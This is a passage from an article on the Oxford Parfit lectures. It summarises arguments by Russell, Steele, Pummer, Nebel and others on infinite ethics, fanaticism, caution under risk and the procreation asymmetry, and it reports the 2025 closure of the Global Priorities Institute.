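*On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) gives a cleaner version with lotteries for happy lives. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if the coin first lands heads on toss 1, 4 on toss 2, 8 on toss 3, and so on. Lotteries X and Y also use a second coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life; if it lands tails, X creates one fewer than twice as many as W. Y is the same as X, but with heads and tails swapped for the second coin.

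| Bonus coin | First heads on toss | W | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Heads | 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tails | 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, where W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. W is therefore better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. Now run one lottery here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, swapping a W for an X makes things worse, and so does swapping the other W for a Y. Yet X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W:

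W + W ≻ X + W ≻ X + Y ∼ W + W

Two copies of W would have to be better than themselves. If only the number of happy lives matters, either separability or stochastic dominance is false. Russell would keep stochastic dominance, because he sees no point in ranking risky options unless the ranking guides us towards better results. But without separability, we might need to know what is happening in the rest of the universe to work out the best thing to do here.

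### Long shots at infinite value

Russell's last problem was a choice between a certain utopia lasting a trillion trillion years and a long shot. The long shot almost certainly brings a trillion trillion years of mediocrity and despair, but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of a utopia that never ends. Under what he called Pascal's Principle, after Pascal's wager on God, any increase in the probability of an infinite good is better than any finite good, however large, so the long shot is the better choice. He said impartiality makes the principle very hard to avoid, but left the technical argument to his handout.

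Russell found the conclusion hard to believe and thought it would leave people with no idea what to do. The value of malaria nets would depend on whether they make it slightly more likely that souls are saved or that someone eventually creates new universes. He disagreed with critics of Pascal who often reply that the wager leads to contradictions because different religions offer different routes to infinite reward. He thought people could compare such routes consistently in principle, but he couldn't imagine how anyone would work out the probabilities.

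His paper examines fanaticism, a similar view about finite goods, on which a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain good. One argument for it, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, uses separability. Suppose a chance *p* of a huge number of lives, N, is better than a much smaller chance *q* of *n* lives. Now add *n* lives in a distant galaxy to both gambles, but only when the first gamble succeeds. By separability the first gamble is still better, so a chance *p* of N + *n* lives is better than the slightly higher chance *p* + *q* of *n* lives. Repeating this trade leads from a certain good to a minuscule chance of an enormous one. Russell replies that separability can't be true in general. The argument needs only a version limited to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, but he asks why anyone would believe that version and not the full one.

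Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to a seemingly absurd result. Suppose someone rejects it and thinks a certain long shot is no better than a safe option. In some cases, their uncertainty about life in the ancient Indus Valley should make them prefer the long shot, even though they know they would return to their original view whatever archaeologists discovered. Russell replies that the principle behind this objection counts against fanaticism. If fanaticism is true, some lotteries are better than any of their possible prizes. Suppose two such lotteries are independent and one is slightly better. Any prize from the better lottery is worse than a ticket for the other, so anyone who chose the better one and learned its result would wish they had chosen the other. Russell doesn't think either argument settles whether fanaticism is true.

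### What each theory has to give up

About 45 minutes into the lecture, Russell compared four theories, all broadly utilitarian.

| Theory | Impartiality | Surely as Good | Better for Everyone | Separability | Avoids Pascal's Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard utilitarianism, for finite cases only | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Doesn't apply |
| Discounting by distance in time or space | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Yes |
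| Impartial theories that drop Surely as Good | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps | No |
| Impartial theories that keep Surely as Good | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up | Gives up | No |

The last row describes a theory Russell was still developing, which he said was very similar to one of Wilkinson's. Discounting requires giving up only one principle in the table. It also settles the hypermatter case. If the hypermatter is buried, the same number of people suffer, but later, and later suffering counts for less, so Dominic would then agree with Parvati.

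Still, the number of principles a theory keeps isn't a good measure of how plausible it is. Hong and Russell accept that discounting seems "wildly unfair". Under discounting, for any benefit to one person, however small, there is some infinite group of people so distant that giving all of them the best possible lives would be worth less. But they find the alternatives just as drastic. If one option is certain to turn out better than another, they think ranking it lower is "changing the subject". Without Better for Everyone, raising everybody's risk of harm could sometimes be an improvement. Denying that gains to one person ever make up for losses to another would mean that saving a drowning child doesn't make the world better if you muddy your shoes doing it.

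Russell suggested two ways to make discounting less objectionable. The rate could be tiny, and it could be vague which rate is correct, so that nobody definitely counts for more than anybody else. He recognised that a tiny rate would greatly reduce the practical importance of his argument. At one part in a billion a year, someone a billion years from now would still count for about 37 per cent as much as someone today. If the future population is large enough, longtermists could accept such a rate and keep their conclusions, though they would have to give up strict impartiality as a premise. Even a tiny rate would affect Pascal's wager, however, because a good enough utopia would be better than a small enough chance of an endless one.

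Russell also mentioned more sceptical responses. Perhaps nothing is better or worse except from a particular point of view, or perhaps impartial judgements of better and worse don't extend to risky choices. Moral principles might not apply to infinite cases, or infinity might be impossible, which he said would be a striking piece of "armchair physics". He had some sympathy with all of these responses. He ended by saying he didn't know whether impartiality was true, whether longtermism was right, or how best to try to do good.

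### Ignoring the rest of the universe

Tarsney and Wilkinson are more hopeful in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023). If the universe already contains infinite value, saving a life doesn't seem to increase the total. They suggest comparing two worlds place by place. Suppose three places have values of 0, 1 and 1 in one world and 1, 0 and 0 in the other, while infinitely many other places have a value of 1 in both. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. They use a similar rule for risky choices. If an action changes the prospects of only finitely many places, people can ignore the rest.

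They think most of our actions are like this. The effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and the universe will probably become unable to support life as we know it. Random fluctuations might keep producing minds forever after that, and our choices might affect which ones appear, but not in any way we could predict.

Russell had warned against this strategy in his lecture. If separability is false, what happens in the places people ignore may affect which option is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson also exclude gambles, such as the hypermatter, that have an infinite expected value but only finite possible results. If one applies their rule to it anyway, and counts suffering as −1 and everything else as 0, the reductions in everybody's risk add up without limit and burying it comes out better. An impartial person who follows the rule must therefore give up Surely as Good.

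They also accept something close to Pascal's Principle. On theories like theirs, any chance of an infinite improvement should take priority over every finite good. They think this strengthens the case for longtermism, since such chances lie almost entirely in the far future, but Russell treats it as a reason to doubt impartiality. They concede that some choices with infinite effects may have no ranking at all. Their approach works well for everyday choices, such as what to have for breakfast. It is least secure for the decisions longtermists care most about, those about humanity's survival, which might affect whether our descendants ever create new universes.

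### Steele on erring on the safe side

Many people would respond to this much uncertainty with caution. In *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation*, Steele (2023) asked whether caution is a moral reason to choose one action over another, and what "caution" would have to mean for that claim to be convincing.

Caution could just mean describing and valuing the consequences of an action correctly. For example, a council might count the cost of repairs after a flood but forget that people might drown. Correcting this mistake may give it a reason to build a higher wall. Steele accepts that caution in this sense is a moral reason, but only trivially, because it just means getting the values right.

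Risk aversion is the obvious candidate for a more distinctive form of caution. A risk-averse council would count the drownings in full, then give them extra weight because they belong to the worse possibilities. Steele argues that risk aversion, as people ordinarily understand it, is not a convincing moral reason for choice. Her alternative requires "an aspirational benchmark or reference point", a level that people ought to aim for. Measuring outcomes against this level can change the relative weight of an action's expected gains and losses.

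The numbers and the rule in the following example are illustrative and are not Steele's. A health service can either save 50 people for certain or choose a risky plan with a 50% chance of saving 110 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The risky plan saves 55 people on average. Suppose that each life short of the benchmark counts twice as much as each life above it.

| Benchmark | Value of the safe plan | Value of the risky plan | Better plan |
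|---|---|---|---|
| 0 lives | 50 | 55 | Risky |
| 50 lives | 0 | −20 | Safe |
| 110 lives | −120 | −110 | Risky |

With a benchmark of 50, the risky plan has an even chance of a gain of 60 and an even chance of a shortfall of 50, which counts as 100. Its expected value is therefore 30 − 50, or −20. The safe plan is better for any benchmark between 10 and 90. The service should choose the risky plan if the benchmark is below 10, because there is little to fall short of, or above 90, because even the safe plan falls far short.

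### Where Steele and Buchak disagree

Buchak and Steele both think it can be right to choose a safer option with a lower expected value, but they disagree about why. Buchak gives a possible result extra weight because it is worse than the other possible results, whereas on a benchmark view it gets extra weight because it falls short of what people should aim for.

The two views can therefore lead to different choices. In the health service example, the risky plan is worth 27.5 on Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², so the safe plan is better. Now suppose that another 100 people will survive under either plan, and that the benchmark stays at 50 survivors. On Buchak's theory the safe plan is still better, by 150 to 127.5. But both plans are now certain to exceed the benchmark, by 100 for the safe plan and by 105 on average for the risky one, so on the other view there is no longer a reason for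 caution.

Buchak and Steele also disagree about choosing for other people. Buchak treats ignorance of their attitudes to risk as a reason for caution, but if Steele is right, it isn't one. A benchmark could still explain why you should put ice on an acquaintance's injured shoulder, since you should at least aim not to make his pain worse. Steele's claim is about moral reasons, so it doesn't imply that people who are risk-averse with their own money are irrational.

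The main difficulty for Steele's proposal is how to choose the benchmark. Using the earlier figures, if the benchmark is the ordinary future and shortfalls count double, existential insurance is worth 4, the health programme 2.1 and the lottery ticket 2, which matches Buchak's ranking. If the benchmark is triumph, insurance and the lottery ticket are both worth 4 and the health programme 3.9, so there is almost no reason to prefer insurance. A promise or a duty of care sometimes settles what people should aim for, but nothing comparable settles it for humanity's distant future, so someone who wants to justify caution, or to avoid it, could simply pick a benchmark that gives the answer they want.

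## 2024 and 2025: duties to create people, and the closure of the Institute

Choosing a benchmark for the distant future is harder still because choices made now also determine who will live then. Pummer discussed this problem in 2024, with carbon emissions as his main example. A serious effort to cut emissions would change when couples conceive, and a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. These effects spread from one generation to the next, so after two centuries nobody alive would have existed if the world had carried on as usual.

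The example is a case of Parfit's non-identity problem. A carbon policy makes life slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now, and gives trillions of future people a much better quality of life. Under business as usual, trillions of other people live instead, with lives that are less good but still worth living. They can't complain about our emissions, because they would never have existed if we had cut them. Business as usual therefore seems worse for nobody, yet it also seems clearly wrong.

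In a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parfit gave a smaller example. Clare can conceive a child now who will die of a disease at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she ought to wait, even though the first child's life would be worth living. Parfit had once explained such cases with the impersonal principle that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist are worse off. He came to think this was a mistake, since many people believe that this part of morality should be about effects on particular people. Under his replacement, the Wide Principle, an outcome is worse in one way if it benefits people less, even when the other outcome would benefit different people. Having the first child would therefore be worse in one way, because living to 40 would benefit that child less than living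 to 80 would benefit the second.

By the same principle, ending human history would make things go very much worse, because so many future people would miss out on good lives. Pummer wanted a solution without that consequence. He agrees that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of people who might exist.

### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

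Pummer starts from a person-affecting view, on which the reasons for and against an act depend wholly on what particular people could say about it from their own points of view. If you could create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness, and you don't, she never exists and so can't complain. If you create Zeke, who has 60 years of suffering, he can complain.

He then distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason makes it wrong not to do something, unless other reasons counter it. A permitting reason, which he called a "justifying" reason in the lecture's abstract, can make an act permissible but never compulsory. Suppose a boulder is about to crush a stranger. If you can stop it by pressing a button, you must. If you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path, you may refuse because you would lose your legs, though you may still choose to make the sacrifice. In general,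 an act is wrong if there is a requiring reason, on balance, to do an alternative, and no strong enough permitting reason to do the act instead.

Suffering in a possible life is a requiring reason not to create it. Happiness is never a requiring reason to create a life, but it can be a permitting reason if the alternative would bring about less happiness.

Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Without permitting reasons, it would be wrong to create her, or anybody else who would ever suffer at all. Her happiness makes it permissible. Now suppose you could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness no longer justifies her suffering, because Bobby would be just as happy without it. You may create Bobby or nobody, but not Amy. The same reasoning applies to the carbon policy if the people who live under business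 as usual would suffer more and be no happier. Pummer largely leaves open how to weigh their suffering against burdens on people alive now.

One person's happiness can also help to justify another's suffering. Pummer thinks you could create billions of very happy people even if this meant creating one person whose life was slightly worse than nothing. He suspects the same is true if the one person is Zeke, but not if the others would be only marginally happy, however many there were.

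### Lives that are only less happy

If you could create either Amy, who would have 40 years of happiness, or Bobby, who would have 60, and neither would suffer, nobody could complain about either choice. You may therefore create Amy. This is the basis for the conclusion in Pummer's abstract that we can have a duty to reduce future suffering but never a duty merely to increase future happiness.

Many people think it would still be wrong to create Amy. Pummer replies that they are probably imagining a life with ordinary troubles. The Amy of his example might appear as an adult on a distant planet, enjoy food and mathematics, never feel even mildly bored, and be perfectly content to die when she does. He also considers whether Amy could complain that she had too little happiness, if an adequate life needs, say, 50 years of it. He thinks this standard would make it wrong to open your fridge for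 a slice of watermelon if doing so somehow created a person who lived for one contented day and died peacefully at sunset.

The reply about imagination fails if Amy and Bobby would each suffer for six months, because those lives are easy to picture and many people think it would be wrong to create Amy. Pummer agrees, and his working paper, which came out the month after the lecture, adds a principle to explain why. A question from Tomi Francis in the audience had helped him see that he needed one. If a person's happiness gives you a permitting reason to create them instead of choosing some alternative, it wholly or partly "silences" their suffering in the comparison with that alternative. Bobby's extra 20 years silence much of his suffering in the comparison with Amy, but nothing silences hers, so on balance there is a requiring reason to create Bobby instead.

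| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May you create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | 60 years happy, no suffering | No |
| 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | 40 years happy, 1 month suffering | Pummer leaves this open |
| 40 years happy, no suffering | 60 years happy, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 years happy, 6 months suffering | 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | No, because of silencing |

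The last row is a large exception to the lecture's conclusion, since the two lives differ only in happiness. The exception matters in practice because nearly every real life contains some suffering. In Pummer's example, a vaccine programme would lead to future people who die at 60 instead of different people who die at 40. If the longer lives contain nine months of suffering and the shorter ones six, there is a duty to invest in the programme as long as the 20 extra years of happiness silence more than three months of suffering.

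But silencing has an odd consequence. When neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer, you may create either. If each life also included one identical headache, creating Amy would be wrong, because Bobby's headache would count for less than hers. The resulting duty is also no stronger than a reason to prevent one headache, although 20 years of happiness are at stake. Parfit's Wide Principle avoids this, since under it the 20 years count directly. Pummer says he isn't committed to this version of silencing.

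### Complaints that go round in a circle

On the view so far, you may create Amy with 40 years of happiness even when you could have created her with 60. Pummer therefore adds a requiring reason to make a person happier if you are going to create that person anyway. But this addition causes a problem in the following case, where the numbers are levels of welfare and a dash means the person never exists.

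| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | – |
| B | – | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | – | 100 |

Bobby can complain about A, because B would have been better for him. Carley can make the same complaint about B, and Amy about C. Every option then seems wrong. Parfit put a case of this kind to the philosopher Larry Temkin in the 1980s. In his talk, Parfit used another to argue against principles that compare two outcomes by considering only the people who exist in both. He thought the three outcomes were plainly equally good.

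Pummer mentions three possible repairs without choosing between them. One is that, if there is a serious complaint against every option, you may choose the one with the weakest complaint against it. Here the complaints are equally strong, so you could choose any of the three options.

### The procreation asymmetry

Pummer built his view to preserve the procreation asymmetry, the claim that it is wrong to create miserable people but not wrong to refrain from creating happy ones. Nebel, who had worked with Parfit while studying at Oxford, gave the 2025 lecture on the asymmetry. According to Heller, he began by separating it from the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood. If the asymmetry is true, it is also not wrong to refuse to press a button that would create happy people on a distant planet.

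Nebel also treated it as a claim about what morality requires, not about what is good. Following Broome, he accepted that the world is better with more happy lives in it. That makes it harder to see why you may refuse to press the button when pressing it would require no sacrifice. His answer was that people aren't required to do everything they ought to do. Employees must wash their hands, for example, but everybody should. Creating happy people may likewise be something we should do but don't have to.

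Pummer goes further. He thinks that even if extra happy people make the world better, which he leaves open, this could never by itself make it a duty to create them. In his view, declining to create a happy person isn't even unkind or irrational.

Nebel's puzzles come from Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which starts with a population of people with excellent lives. Adding people whose lives are worth living but much less good, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Evening out welfare so that the newcomers gain more than the original people lose then seems to be an improvement. But everyone in this larger population is worse off than the original people were, and repeating these steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel turned the paradox into a puzzle about which choices are permissible.

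### How a duty to create people arises

The numbers below are illustrative, but the options are Nebel's. He explains the puzzle between about 27 and 32 minutes into the recording.

| Option | Ann | Each of ten Bobs | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | – | 4 |
| Unequal Big | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Equal Big | 4 | 4 | 44 |

The two larger populations are Unequal Big and Equal Big. In Equal Big, Ann is worse off by 1 and each of the ten Bobs is better off by 3. Nebel's "Not-Elitism" principle forbids choosing an option if an alternative is more equal and benefits more people than it harms, each by more than anyone loses. The principle therefore forbids choosing Unequal Big.

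Ann is better off in Unequal Big than in Small, and the added people, the Bobs, have lives worth living. According to the "Benign Addition" principle, if you may choose Small, you may also choose an option that makes everybody in Small better off and adds happy people. But you may not choose Unequal Big, so you may not choose Small either.

Only Equal Big is left. Ann has 4 in both Small and Equal Big, so they differ only in the ten extra people. Two principles that seemed harmless together imply a duty to create happy people, even though doing so benefits nobody who would have existed anyway.

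Pummer accepts a similar result. In his example, you can do nothing, press a red button or press a green one. The red button saves a man called Fred from breaking his toe and creates Amy, who will have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. The green button creates Bobby, who will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, but does nothing for Fred. Amy's happiness silences her suffering when the alternative is to create nobody, so you must press the red button rather than do nothing. You must also create Bobby rather than Amy, so you have to press the green button, even though Fred then breaks his toe. Pummer finds this plausible, though he notes that a revised version of silencing would let you do nothing.

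### Wrongs require victims

Nebel wanted to avoid such duties. He proposed that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and Heller reports a two-part test for when that happens:

1. An act wrongs a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some option that is better overall.
2. It doesn't wrong them if the only way to make them better off would wrong somebody else whom the original act doesn't wrong.

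Suppose that the option with the higher total is better overall. Unequal Big wrongs the Bobs, because each of them has 1 and would have had 4 in Equal Big, which is better overall. The second part of the test doesn't excuse this, since Equal Big doesn't wrong Ann. She would have been better off in Unequal Big, but Unequal Big is worse overall.

If you choose Small, Ann has 4. She could have had 5 in Unequal Big, which is better than Small, so the first part of the test gives her a complaint. But the only way to give her more is to choose Unequal Big, which would wrong the Bobs. The Bobs don't exist in Small, so choosing it can't wrong them, and the second part of the test cancels Ann's complaint. Small and Equal Big are both permissible, and Unequal Big is wrong. Nebel keeps Not-Elitism and gives up Benign Addition.

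On this test, an option you don't take can affect what you may do. Without Equal Big, choosing Unequal Big would wrong nobody, so Ann's complaint against Small would stand and you would have to create the Bobs for her sake. If Equal Big is available, you may choose Small, which leaves Ann with 4 and the Bobs uncreated. Similarly, on Pummer's view, you may create Amy only if you can't create Bobby instead.

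The test has a more serious difficulty with carbon emissions. Business as usual doesn't make future people worse off, because they wouldn't have existed under the carbon policy. If every wrong must have a victim in Nebel's sense, business as usual isn't wrong. Pummer doesn't decide whether creating Amy instead of Bobby wrongs Amy, but he says that if it doesn't, we should reject the idea that every wrong act wrongs someone. Nebel offered his test only as a starting point, and a broader account of wronging might deal with the problem. As it stands, the test is better at explaining why we needn't create happy people than why we should care which people we create.

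### An argument against the asymmetry

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, reaches a similar puzzle through two successive choices. The first button creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life. It seems worth pressing. The second button takes back the stranger's extra year and extends the new person's life to 90. Since the new person is now certain to exist, 20 more years for them seem more important than one for the stranger. Pressing both buttons creates a happy person who lives to 90 and leaves the stranger unaffected. If each step is worth taking, a single button with the same result should be worth pressing too.

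Someone could refuse to press the first button because they know the second will follow. Adelstein thinks this is irrational, because it would mean turning down a good option because it leads to another good option. The same objection applies to giving up Benign Addition, since on Nebel's view the availability of Equal Big makes it wrong to choose Unequal Big, which would otherwise be an improvement on Small.

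But Adelstein is mainly arguing against the stronger claim that there is no reason at all to create happy people, and he says he isn't trying to prove that creating them is obligatory. Nebel can agree that we ought to press the single button but deny that we must, and Pummer can agree that there is some reason to press it. To refute either of them, Adelstein would need to show that each step is a duty. He comes close with the second button, which he says it would be clearly immoral not to press, but a duty to press the first is more doubtful if the stranger will lose the extra year anyway.

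Adelstein also quotes a 2016 argument by Pummer about a button that would create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets without making anyone worse off. Pummer thought then that it would be wrong not to press it, but he has since changed his mind.

### GPI's closure and the future of the lecture

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about six weeks after Nebel's lecture. It gave no reason in its closing statement, which listed 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship for young researchers, and a training programme in economics whose graduates had gone on to universities such as Berkeley, Chicago and MIT. GPI's list of publications includes work by five of the six Parfit lecturers, all but Steele. The institute left its research agendas online for others to take up, and invited readers to sign up for news of any future project with the same mission.

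By then the lecture already had a second host, the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which had organised the 2025 event jointly with GPI. The organisers listed on OxTalks, the university's events listing, are Roger Crisp, who directs the Uehiro institute, and GPI's Andreas Mogensen, the critic of Buchak's argument about risk. The Uehiro institute was less than a year old. It had grown out of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with money from the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education.

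Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy still calls the series annual under its new host, but the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) says the lecture takes place "biannually". Although the word strictly means twice a year, here it probably means every two years, which would put the next lecture in 2027.

The institute also has a separate series of annual lectures in practical ethics. Miranda Fricker of New York University gave the lectures in June 2026, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2026 Lectures* (2026). By late November 2026 there was no sign of a Parfit lecture that year, or of an announcement for 2027.
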